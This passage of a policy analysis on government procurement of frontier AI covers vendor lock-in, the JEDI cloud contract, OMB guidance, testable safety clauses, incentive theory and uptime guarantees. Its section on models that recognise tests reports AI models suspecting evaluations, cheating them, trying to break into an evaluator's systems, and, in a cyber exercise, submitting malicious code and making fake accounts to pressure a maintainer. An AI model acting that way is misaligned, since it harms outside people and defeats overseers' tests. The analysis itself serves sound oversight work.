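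Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, replied that problems arise after the first award. Price is a poor basis for choosing a bidder when the buyer also cares about quality and reliability. The contract has to be long, because a vendor won't lay cables for a customer who may leave next year, and a long contract can't cover everything that might happen. By the time it ends, the winner has the equipment and experience, so newcomers can no longer compete on equal terms.

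His main example was cable television in Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited bids for a 15-year contract and chose the company with the lowest monthly fee for basic service, leaving the price of additional channels to be agreed later. The bidding proved misleading, and the city and the company later argued about price, quality and delays. The contract allowed Oakland to take over the company's assets and transfer them to another operator, but the city was unable or unwilling to do so.

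Later studies of cable television gave Demsetz more support. Crocker and Masten report that only 7 of 3,516 American communities changed supplier at renewal, which suggests incumbents had a very large advantage. Yet when Mark Zupan compared 59 renewed contracts with 66 new ones, he found significant differences in only two of six terms, the number of channels and the price of the leading pay tier. He thought reputation, penalty clauses and the cities' bargaining power had restrained the incumbents. Robin Prager judged the results in 92 Massachusetts communities "quite favorable", although in her later national survey more than a fifth of communities reported problems such as major disputes, delays or poor quality.

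*Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract*, a study of a 30-year contract to run London Underground's power network, found none of the problems seen in Oakland. But London Underground had to put a lot of effort into monitoring, which a buyer with few technical staff might not have managed.

Williamson's conditions apply unevenly to frontier AI.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
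|---|---|
| The buyer cares about more than price | Yes. Two models at the same price may differ in accuracy, security and how often they refuse |
| The contract can't foresee what the buyer will need | Yes, and more than for cable. The agency may be using a different model within months of signing |
| The supplier must make large, lasting investments for this buyer | Partly. Models and ordinary chips can serve other customers, but a classified site may have no other use |
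| The winner gains advantages that newcomers can't match | Partly. A rival may soon offer a better model, but it won't have the approvals, the connections to agency systems or the experience |

Rapid change in AI models weakens one part of Williamson's argument. Oakland's cables stayed useful for many years, but a vendor's lead in model quality may not last until the next budget. An agency doesn't have to sign a 15-year contract to get a vendor to build an ordinary cloud service, so it can invite new bids often. Fast change also makes the first competition less informative, because the winner will soon replace the model it offered. The agency is choosing a company and its future products, and the bids contain little information about those products.

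Suppose every company can serve an agency for $10 million a year, contracts last three years, and changing vendors would cost the agency $6 million. At renewal, the incumbent can charge just under $12 million a year and still be cheaper for the agency than switching to a rival that bids $10 million. Bidders who expect that extra $6 million can afford to offer the first contract for $8 million a year. Over the six years, the agency pays about $60 million, the same as if changing vendors cost nothing.

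In this example, Demsetz is right about the total and Williamson is right about the second contract. The agency pays no more overall only because companies competed for the first contract. If it awarded the first contract without competition, it could pay $10 million a year and then $12 million, with nothing to offset the increase.

Frontier AI companies' very low opening prices fit this pattern, though the companies may have had other reasons for offering them, such as publicity. In November GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said agencies had relied heavily on trials and discounts and would have to pay full price as these ended. According to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*, he expected the expiring deals to slow federal use of AI over the following eight to ten months. An agency that can reduce its use is less trapped than Oakland was, but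 one that has already redesigned its work around the model may have to pay the higher price.

### JEDI and its successor

The Pentagon tried a single large award for cloud computing before it bought frontier AI. CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* explains that the Pentagon invited bids in July 2018 for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), which would have provided commercial cloud services for its classified and unclassified networks. Microsoft won the contract, worth up to $10 billion, in 2019.

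Amazon challenged the award. It claimed it had lost because President Trump was biased against its founder, Jeff Bezos, and in 2020 a judge issued an injunction, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Department of Defense Cancels the Controversial $10B JEDI Cloud Contract*. In 2021 the Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss Amazon's case. The department cancelled JEDI about two months later, on 6 July, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

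The department gave changes in technology as its reason. Nix and Capaccio (2021) quote its statement that the long-delayed contract no longer met its requirements. According to the Air Force Sustainment Center, John Sherman, then acting chief information officer, said the department had planned JEDI when its needs were different and it knew less about cloud computing. He thought several clouds would serve the department better than one.

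The replacement was the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability (JWCC). The department first planned to ask only Microsoft and Amazon for proposals, because its market research had found that both could meet its requirements (Nextgov, *Pentagon cancels JEDI contract*, 2021). In December 2022 it gave contracts to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, which share a $9 billion ceiling and compete for individual orders.

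JEDI is better evidence about the lawsuits and delays a winner-takes-all award can cause than about what happens when a government depends on one supplier, because the department cancelled the contract before it came to depend on Microsoft. Amazon stood to lose up to $10 billion of business, so it had good reason to sue, and the department spent three years without the cloud it had asked for. A delay that long would be worse for AI, since every model in the original bids would be obsolete by the end of it.

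JWCC's history also shows that a buyer who wants several vendors may find few that qualify. The department began with two candidate vendors, and buyers of AI for classified networks started with one. The allegation of presidential bias, however, was specific to JEDI and is weak evidence about exclusive contracts in general.

### What federal guidance asks of agencies

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued instructions to civil agencies on vendor dependence. *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) warns agencies against "significant and costly dependencies on a single vendor". It tells them to make sure they can leave a vendor, but it does not forbid single-vendor contracts or require a second supplier.

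OMB says agencies should look for anything that could tie them to a vendor when they try out its products. When they invite bids, they should generally ask for portable data and models, clear licences, transparent prices and a handover of knowledge. Where applicable, the contract must include terms that keep the cost of switching from becoming prohibitive. It must also let the agency test the system regularly. In independent tests, the agency must use its own data, which the vendor should not be able to see.

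These rules apply to bids agencies have invited since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them. Covering extensions is useful because an agency that signed a weak contract in 2024 has to reconsider its terms before extending it. "Model portability" is harder to apply to frontier AI. OMB's examples include rights to code and models the vendor produces under the contract, but a developer is unlikely to hand over a commercial model it built beforehand.

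The memorandum excludes the intelligence agencies and AI that is part of a national security system. OMB's protections therefore don't cover the classified networks, where there have been the fewest vendors to choose from.

In its April 2026 audit, GAO examined 13 AI purchases by four agencies. Most of the trade-offs it describes are between speed and control. An agency that writes its own requirements gets terms that suit it but may wait a long time, while one that accepts a vendor's terms has less say over them but gets improvements sooner. GAO concluded that it was too soon to tell which approaches work best.

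The need for speed tends to favour an agency's existing vendor, because extending a contract is quicker than holding a competition. Two of GAO's cases suggest how agencies can compare vendors without a very long delay. Officials on the Pentagon's Maven targeting programme gave small contracts to several AI companies and tested their products before making larger commitments. GSA was testing several companies' products for USAi before awarding contracts of more than one year.

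Maven's officials also found that money and competition were not enough to hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. The early contracts lacked clear requirements, so officials added performance measures to later ones. Other agencies may have to learn this for themselves, because none of the four agencies was systematically recording lessons from its AI purchases, but all four agreed to start.

### Where the money goes

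Federal spending on AI is concentrated in the Defense Department. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, counted 1,743 AI contracts. The department held 1,319 of them, with 98.9 per cent of the potential value.

| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money that agencies had committed | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value of contracts | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

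Potential value includes orders that the government may never place, so the 98.9 per cent is a share of what it could spend. According to Brookings, 28 of 441 federal agencies had AI contracts in 2026, up from 17 in 2022.

Concentration among vendors is harder to measure. Dawson and colleagues report that Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC dominate total contract value, while 87 per cent of vendors hold only one or two contracts. None of those five is a leading developer of frontier models. If three of them built their products on the same model, the government would depend on one developer for all three, although a count of contractors would show healthy competition.

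Figures on competition across the Defense Department are more worrying, though they aren't specific to AI. Bloomberg Government's *Thousands of Pentagon Vendors Operate Mostly Without Competition* (2026) found 7,294 companies that each received at least 90 per cent of their unclassified Army, Navy or Air Force money without competing for it. Together they received $97 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, which was up 57 per cent and made up nearly a quarter of the three services' contract spending.

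The Army has also organised two large programmes around single companies, and some of the terms are public. Neither company is a frontier AI developer, but a government could use the same kind of contract with one. Palantir's agreement, from July 2025, combines 75 earlier contracts and runs for up to ten years, with a ceiling of $10 billion. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, signed a ten-year agreement in March 2026 that replaces more than 120 separate purchases and has a ceiling of $20 billion, according to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026).

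The Army says these agreements make buying faster and cheaper. It has not promised to spend the money, and Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, said of his company's deal that "there's no money attached to it". The terms therefore let the Army stop buying at little cost. But each order may connect more of its work to the same company's software, and an official in a hurry will find it easier to place another order than to start a new competition.

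### Designs between one vendor and several

An agency can keep most of the advantages of a single vendor by giving one vendor most of the work and keeping a second as a backup. The backup has to handle real work, or its connections and approvals will be out of date when the agency needs them. The benefits office, which gets 1,000 questions a minute, might send 50 a minute to the backup every day and all 1,000 for one morning each quarter. It would also have to reserve enough computing capacity for the backup to handle 20 times its usual load, or the backup couldn't take over from the main vendor.

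Short contracts suit a market in which the best model keeps changing. They work badly if each competition takes as long as the Department of Veterans Affairs described, because a one-year contract would end before the agency had chosen its next vendor. Agencies can avoid much of the delay by approving several companies once and then holding a quick competition for each order, as under JWCC. Observer reports that in September 2026 the Army finished a three-phase competition for ammunition-management software in six weeks. Palantir won, so a short competition can still end with the same supplier.

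Whichever design it chooses, an agency may need rules for the companies its vendors depend on. Eyre suggests requiring more than one cloud provider, banning the fees that clouds charge for moving data out, and requiring cloud companies to treat rivals' products the same as their own. The last rule matters when the host also sells a competing model, as Google, which hosts Claude, does. If the host could give a reserve model its slowest chips, that model would be of little use as a backup.

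A government could also choose one vendor for each security level, perhaps one for public information, another for sensitive files and a third for secret networks. No company would then serve the whole state, and each would need only one kind of approval. But each level would still have a single vendor, and if the one on the secret network failed, the other two couldn't take over until they were cleared to work there. An agency that can afford only one backup vendor should probably have it at the highest level, where a replacement takes longest to approve, and accept a single vendor for work it could move to an ordinary commercial service within days.

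## Whether safety can be written as a contract requirement and tested

Holding one contractor responsible for results works only if the agency can tell when the contractor hasn't delivered them, which is harder for safety than for availability. A model can answer thousands of questions correctly and then state a benefit rule that doesn't exist, and two officials may disagree about whether a particular answer was unsafe.

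### Five kinds of safety term

Safety terms in AI contracts fall into five kinds, and each needs different proof of a breach.

| Kind of term | Example | What the agency must prove | Who usually holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to supply | A report on the vendor's tests of each new version | The report is missing, late or incomplete | The agency |
| Tests to pass | At most 1 per cent of draft letters may misstate a rule | The model failed the agreed test, run in the agreed way | Whoever runs the test |
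| Behaviour forbidden | The model shall not write to claimants without a caseworker's approval | The model did it, and the contract makes the contractor liable | The company that keeps the logs |
| Changes and incidents to report | Thirty days' notice before a new model replaces the old one | The event happened, and the contractor didn't report it in time | The vendor |
| Rights to inspect and suspend | The agency may test the model or stop using it | For inspection, that the contractor refused access; for suspension, often nothing | The agency |

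The agency learns least about safety from the terms that are easiest to enforce. A missing report is easy to spot, but a vendor can deliver every report on time for a dangerous model. A ban addresses the harm directly, but the agency needs the logs to prove a violation. If the ban includes a word such as "intentionally", as OpenAI's surveillance clause does, the agency also has to prove intent. Unreported changes to the model are hard to detect from outside unless the agency regularly asks it the same questions and compares the answers.

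Testing is the only way to measure how often the model fails, so a contract for results depends mainly on whether the agency can write a good test.

### Turning "the model must be safe" into a testable term

Suppose the benefits office wants safe drafts of its letters to claimants. A judge could do little with "the model must be safe". The office has to define a failure, choose the test questions, set a threshold and decide when to test again. It might write:

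*A draft letter fails if it states an amount, deadline or eligibility rule that differs from the agency's manual on the day of the test. Two caseworkers shall mark each draft separately, and a third shall decide if they disagree. The agency shall draw 300 questions at random from the previous quarter's work, remove personal details and keep the questions from the contractor. The model passes if no draft fails. The agency shall repeat the test with new questions before staff use any materially changed version. After a failure, the contractor may try once more, and must first explain in writing what it has changed.*

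Comparing each draft letter with a manual means the parties don't have to argue about what "harm" means. Random selection stops either side from choosing questions that suit it. The limit on retries matters because a bad model sometimes passes by luck. A model that gets one letter in a hundred wrong has about a 5 per cent chance of passing this test on a single attempt, and about a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten.

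The specimen covers only factual errors in letters. A model could pass it and still reveal one claimant's file to another, or alter a case record it should only have read. Each of those failures needs its own definition and test, and the agency has to anticipate them.

### How many clean tests a limit needs

The figure of 300 comes from a short calculation. If a model fails each question with probability *p*, and the questions are independent, its chance of answering *n* questions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The agency wants this chance to be no more than 5 per cent for any model worse than its limit, so it sets:

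(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after *n* tests with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The table assumes that marking each draft takes five minutes of staff time in total and that the model changes materially six times a year.

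| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Marking time per test | Marking time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | About 300 | 25 hours | 150 hours |
| 0.1 per cent | About 3,000 | 250 hours | 1,500 hours |
| 0.01 per cent | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours | 15,000 hours |

At 1,000 questions a minute, the benefits office sends the model 480,000 questions in an eight-hour day. A model that just meets a 1 per cent error limit would get 4,800 of them wrong, and one that just meets a 0.01 per cent limit would get 48 wrong. The 1 per cent limit may be good enough if a caseworker checks every draft, but not if the letters go straight to claimants.

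A test that allows no failures can also reject a good model. A model that fails on one question in a thousand has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by the 1 per cent limit, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 300 questions. If the agency instead asks about 630 questions and allows up to two failures, it gets the same protection against a bad model, and the good model's chance of rejection drops to about 3 per cent. The agency then has to mark roughly twice as many answers.

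The calculation assumes the questions are independent. Suppose the office writes 30 questions, with ten versions of each. If the model gets all ten versions of a question right or all ten wrong, the office has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

The bound also applies only to questions like those in the test. A fraudster who wants a neighbour's file will keep rewording his request until one version works, and a random sample of ordinary questions will contain very few such attempts. Random tests therefore measure routine errors well, but measuring resistance to attack requires testers who try to break the model.

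### Accuracy, assessment and suspension in the GSA clause

The GSA clause includes duties to supply documents and report changes, and a right to suspend the model. Legal 500, Mondaq and FedScoop mention no test that a model must pass.

According to Mondaq, the June draft would have required contractors to ensure that the model was truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The Business Software Alliance objected that nobody can guarantee factual accuracy from inherently probabilistic systems. It also saw a contradiction in requiring contractors to reduce bias without filtering the model's output in ways that officials might consider ideological. The final clause instead requires "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity.

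This makes a breach much harder to prove. If the benefits office finds that 5 per cent of its letters misstate a rule, it has shown that the model is unreliable, but not that the contractor made too little effort. To show that, it would need records of the model's training or configuration, most of which the developer holds. The contractor could also argue that its rivals' models do no better.

One part of the accuracy duty may be stricter. As FedScoop quotes it, the sentence also requires that the contractor "must acknowledge uncertainty" where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. On a literal reading, "reasonable efforts" doesn't qualify this requirement. An agency could test it by asking the model questions that the agency's manual doesn't answer and counting how often the model invents an answer.

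The government may test for ideological content, bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. But without an agreed threshold, a bad score doesn't by itself put the contractor in breach. GSA removed the list of "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to those principles on request, as FedScoop reported. To comply, a contractor would have to look elsewhere for the standard, probably in the underlying executive order.

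A bad score is more useful as a reason to stop using a model. The June draft let the government suspend a model until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with performance issues. The final clause allows suspension "at any time", so the agency doesn't have to prove anything. An agency can use this power freely if it has a second vendor, but otherwise it would be suspending its own service. FedScoop reports that if the government terminates for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 per cent of the affected order.

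### Notice of a changed or withdrawn model

Model changes are the part of the GSA clause where a breach is easiest to prove, because GSA attached deadlines to them.

| Event | Notice the contractor must give |
|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days beforehand, in writing |
| A change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers worse | Within seven calendar days |
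| The provider announces a model's withdrawal | Within five business days of the provider's notice |

Thirty days is long enough for the benefits office to run its 300-question test, which takes 25 hours to mark. A 30,000-question test would occupy about 16 people full-time for the month. The Defense Department has the same difficulty with its goal of being able to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. In that time it can check for common failures but can't put a tight upper limit on how often rare ones occur.

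The seven-day rule seems to let a weaker version into service before the agency hears about it. Over five working days, the benefits office could send that version 2.4 million questions. The rule also works only if someone has measured the decline, and an integrator that never tests the developer's updates may honestly have nothing to report. The agency can protect itself by testing the model when the contract begins and writing the score into the contract as the baseline for judging whether performance has "materially" declined.

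When a developer withdraws a model, the time left to test its replacement depends on how much notice the developer gave. According to PilieroMazza, the June draft would have required contractors to make reasonable efforts to keep the old and new models available together for 30 days after a major version and 15 days after a minor one. Legal 500 describes a duty in the final clause to make best efforts to provide the successor, but mentions no overlap period. An agency can add one to its order. Without an overlap, staff can't put the same questions to both models or go back to the old one if the new one fails its test.

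### The European clauses and an earlier American memorandum

European buyers can use a template that requires testing, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). It is a voluntary working document, which the Commission says is not its official position. Before delivery, the supplier must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and must do this in the buyer's own environment if the buyer asks. A limit of 1 per cent, supported by 300 clean tests, would fit this wording well.

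But the buyer still has to supply the numbers, because the EU model clauses require an "appropriate level" of accuracy and leave the actual levels to an annex. The procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells complained in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2025 revision had barely changed the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. He had already criticised the 2023 version, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, for leaving the human oversight measures entirely undefined in their annex. An agency without technical staff may well sign with the annex half empty, which would leave it with little more than a general requirement that the model be safe.

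The supplier also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and carries out the conformity assessment, which checks whether its own system meets the clauses. It must repeat this assessment after a "Substantial Modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This trigger is partly circular, because the parties may need to reassess the system to find out whether the change affected compliance. A supplier could also avoid reassessment by listing future updates in its first assessment. GSA's trigger is easier to apply, since replacing a model plainly counts, but GSA requires only notice and leaves the retest to the agency.

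In other respects the European clauses are stronger. The system must comply throughout the contract, the supplier must correct faults immediately, and the people overseeing the system must be able to stop it. The supplier must keep the logs it controls and hand them over when the contract ends, and the buyer may add a right to see them in real time. The Commission also offers a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk. According to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, only the high-risk version requires a conformity assessment and a quality management system.

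The United States took an approach closer to the European one in 2024. OMB Memorandum M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, set extra contract requirements for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Agencies were to obtain documents about training and testing, monitor performance throughout the contract and have vendors report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours. These duties depended on how the agency used the AI, unlike those in the GSA clause, which depend on whether government data enters or leaves the model. Like the Commission, OMB left agencies to choose their own thresholds. OMB rescinded the memorandum in April 2025, when it issued the current instructions on vendor dependence, so agencies had little time to show whether the approach worked.

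### What vendors neglect when agencies pay for test results

Even a well-written test may change what the vendor works on. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on tested skills and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't cover.

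In a simple version of their model, a contractor divides its effort between measured work (task 1) and unmeasured work (task 2). The buyer chooses α, the reward for each unit of measured performance. The best reward is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the buyer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes costlier as the contractor does more of it. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra work on one task raises the cost of the other. In the denominator, *r* is the contractor's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement. A higher value of either makes a large reward less attractive.

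The subtraction in the numerator lowers the best reward when the tasks compete for the same staff. Each extra unit of measured effort then removes C₁₂/C₂₂ units of unmeasured effort, and the buyer loses B₂ for each of those. Suppose C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, C₁₂ is 0.5, rσ² is 1 and B₁ is 10. If the unmeasured work has no value, the best reward is about 5.7. It falls to about 2.9 if the unmeasured work is worth as much as the measured work, and to zero if it is worth twice as much, in which case the buyer does better to pay a fixed price.

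The benefits office might measure whether letters are accurate but not how well the system resists fraudsters. A large bonus for accurate letters could then lead the contractor to move engineers away from security. The more the agency cares about dangers it can't test for, the less money it should tie to the results of the tests it has.

The conclusion reverses if work on one task also helps with the other. For example, work that stops a model from inventing benefit rules may also stop it from inventing facts elsewhere. C₁₂ would then be negative, and a reward for one task would improve both. Nobody has measured which case is more common in frontier AI, and it probably varies by type of danger.

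In the theory, a fixed price works only because the worker puts in some effort without a bonus, as a developer with a reputation to protect probably would. The reward also has to be large enough to notice. A penalty on one agency's order is unlikely to redirect the research of a company that serves millions of customers, though it may well change how an integrator configures the product for that agency.

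### Models that recognise tests

Contract tests also assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as it does at work. Buyers of frontier models have growing reason to doubt this. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

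The 96 per cent figure is not a rate of deception, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without behaving better as a result. But that suspicion does weaken the statistical evidence from testing. Three hundred tests without a failure limit the failure rate to about 1 per cent under test conditions, but not in real work if the model can tell the two apart. The problem is probably worse for some tests than for others. To check for forbidden behaviour, agencies need scenarios such as an AI agent finding an unguarded password, which look more like tests than questions copied from last quarter's casework do.

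An earlier incident shows that a model can also behave worse because it believes it is being tested. In a cybersecurity exercise, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm.

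Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

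A contractor could use such reasoning as a defence, arguing that a failed test doesn't count because the model thought nobody was real. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence anyway. A contract can adopt their advice in one sentence: *A failure counts whatever the model's recorded reasoning about whether it is in a test.*

A pass is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An agency can expect the improvement to carry over to real work if training explains it, but not if awareness of the test does.

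Some models may pass a test by cheating. AISI has caught models cheating in its evaluations, and it treats the number of cases it has found as a minimum because its monitor may miss some. In one evaluation that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

Tests of agents also tend to be small, since each run can involve many steps. Even if all 43 runs in the July exercise had finished without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been about 7 per cent, which a buyer would be unlikely to accept when the failures are attacks on strangers.

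### Checks that don't rely on a staged test

Oversight also continues after delivery. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. For routine errors, monitoring in use mostly avoids the problem of test awareness. Each month, the benefits office could pick 300 real drafts at random and have caseworkers mark them. The model would have written those drafts in ordinary use, so there would have been no test for it to recognise. But some claimants may receive the wrong letters before the errors are found.

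Monitoring an agent is harder, because the danger may lie in one step out of hundreds. Typically, one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to AISI, which found that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. An agency may also see less than AISI does. The GSA clause gives the agency a summary of the steps the system recorded, but MeriTalk notes that the summary doesn't include an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. The Business Software Alliance had asked GSA to exclude such reasoning, partly to protect trade secrets.

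Undisclosed tests keep a vendor from preparing for the exact questions, which also reduces the distortion that Holmström and Milgrom described. The alliance replied that companies can't build products to a standard they aren't allowed to see. It wanted public test suites, advance notice and limits on how often the government could test. The agency could give both sides most of what they want by publishing its definition of failure, its threshold and last year's questions, and keeping only the current questions secret. Publishing the definition would also make it harder for officials to fail a company for its politics. But a model may still recognise a secret test from its style.

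Independent evaluators help because a vendor has a reason to grade its own work generously. AISI ran the exercise in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, and AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day. Outside evaluators may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards, which a reseller can't provide, so the contract has to secure the developer's consent before the award. Evaluators also need a secure test environment. AISI, for example, no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests.

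Process duties require the vendor to take specific steps, such as keeping logs, investigating each serious failure within a week or giving staff a way to stop the system. An agency can prove a breach without knowing why the model behaved as it did. But a vendor can complete every step and still supply an unsafe model, so these duties work best alongside tests.

The most useful process duties may be those that limit what the model can reach. After the July incident, AISI concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The benefits office could apply the same principle by requiring that the model be unable to connect to the payment system or send a letter without a caseworker. An engineer can check both restrictions in an afternoon by trying to make the connections himself, and the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets the test.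 But whoever runs the network and the cloud has to keep those restrictions in place, and that may not be the company that signed the contract.

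## Whether a service level can be guaranteed when others run the infrastructure

A company can promise 99.9 per cent availability even if it runs only one of the layers that might fail. An agency can check that promise just by counting failed requests. But if the cooling breaks down in someone else's data centre, the contractor can do little more than refund part of the bill and press the host to fix it quickly.

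### Seven things a contract can measure

The benefits office could ask for seven kinds of service level. Companies measure speed in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| Service level | Example | In vendors' standard terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The service works for 99.9 per cent of each month | Often, but not on every tier |
| Response time | The typical answer arrives at 50 tokens a second or faster | For some models, usually with reserved capacity |
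| Throughput at peak | The service accepts 4,000 questions a minute in the enrolment month | Only if the customer reserves it |
| Model version | The office may stay on a tested version for six months | Partly, since some reservations cover a single version |
| Answer quality | At most 1 per cent of draft letters misstate a rule | No |
| Recovery time | The service returns within four hours of any failure | No |
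| Support | An engineer replies within 15 minutes, day or night | Usually in a separate support plan |

An average uptime of 99.9 per cent over a year allows almost nine hours of downtime, all of which could fall on the last day of enrolment. An office with a hard deadline may therefore need a limit on recovery time more than a higher uptime percentage, and it will have to negotiate that limit.

### What cloud hosts and developers promise

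Cloud hosts make the clearest promises about availability. In its *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), Amazon's cloud company, AWS, promises commercially reasonable efforts to keep Bedrock working for 99.9 per cent of each month. Microsoft (2025) sets the same target for its Foundry service, but only for the models it calls Azure Direct Models. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets a target of 99.5 per cent, or 95 per cent for models that Google designates for shorter availability.

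| Host | Target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Credit if the service fails all month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.9% | 43 minutes | 100% |
| Microsoft | 99.9% | 43 minutes | 25% |
| Google | 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 50% |
| Google, shorter-availability models | 95% | 36 hours | 50% |

Developers promise less to customers who buy directly. According to Anthropic's *Service tiers*, ordinary requests to its API get "best-effort availability". Anthropic no longer sells its Priority Tier, which had a 99.5 per cent target, and existing commitments don't cover most of its newest models. The French developer Mistral offers 99.5 per cent on its top tier and nothing on the others, according to its *Priority Tier*. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* promises 99.9 per cent, but only to enterprise customers who reserve capacity for at least 30 days.

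Vendors tend to make the weakest promises for their newest models. Google commits to a speed only for its Gemini 2.5 models, which are effectively several generations old, and OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* confirms that GPT-6 Astra has no guaranteed speed in that mode. An agency that follows Hegseth's instruction to deploy models within 30 days of release may therefore be choosing the least reliable service available.

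Each host also excludes some failures from its target. AWS does not count those caused by software that leads to "repeated model crashes or an inoperable model". If an agency uses Claude through Bedrock and the model keeps crashing, AWS can say that its target doesn't apply, and the agency has no contract with Anthropic. Microsoft excludes maintenance it announces five days ahead, and Google excludes errors caused by its usage quotas.

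The way a company measures availability can matter as much as the target. Suppose a fault makes 4 per cent of the benefits office's requests fail throughout a month, or 19,200 each working day. AWS averages the share of requests that succeed in each five-minute period, so if requests arrived around the clock, it would record 96 per cent availability and owe a 25 per cent credit. Google counts downtime only when more than 5 per cent of requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, so it would record 100 per cent and owe nothing.

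AWS also counts any five-minute period without requests as fully available. If an office works 176 hours in a 30-day month, the other 544 hours count as available, and so do any periods during an outage when staff have stopped sending requests. Microsoft's *How to read a service-level agreement (SLA)* advises customers to check such rules because the same outage can produce different percentages. An agency could avoid most of the problem by measuring only its own working hours and sending a test request every minute.

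### The arithmetic of four layers

Suppose the model works 99.5 per cent of the time, and the cloud host, login service and network each work 99.9 per cent of the time. A caseworker needs all four at once. If they fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more or less likely, the chance that all four are working is:

0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 = 0.992

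The service is therefore down for 0.8 per cent of a 720-hour month, or about 5.7 hours, even though every supplier has met its own target.

Adding a second model with the same availability would have limited benefit if both models depended on the same cloud host, login service and network. Both models would be down together only 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about a minute a month, but the three shared layers would still stop the service for about 2.2 hours a month. If the second model had its own version of every layer, the service would stop only when both chains failed at once, which would happen 0.008 × 0.008 of the time, or about three minutes a month.

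| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| A contract promise of 99.9% | 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| One model and three other layers | 99.2% | 5.7 hours |
| Two models on the same three layers | 99.7% | 2.2 hours |
| Two models on fully separate layers | 99.99% | About 3 minutes |

The 99.5 per cent figure for the model is realistic, though too high for some periods. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put the Claude API at about 99.05 per cent over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. With the same three layers beneath it, that would mean about nine hours of downtime a month, though this calculation counts twice any API failures that began in the host's layers. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) estimated OpenAI's overall availability at 99.76 per cent, compared with 99.99 per cent for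 the payments company Stripe.

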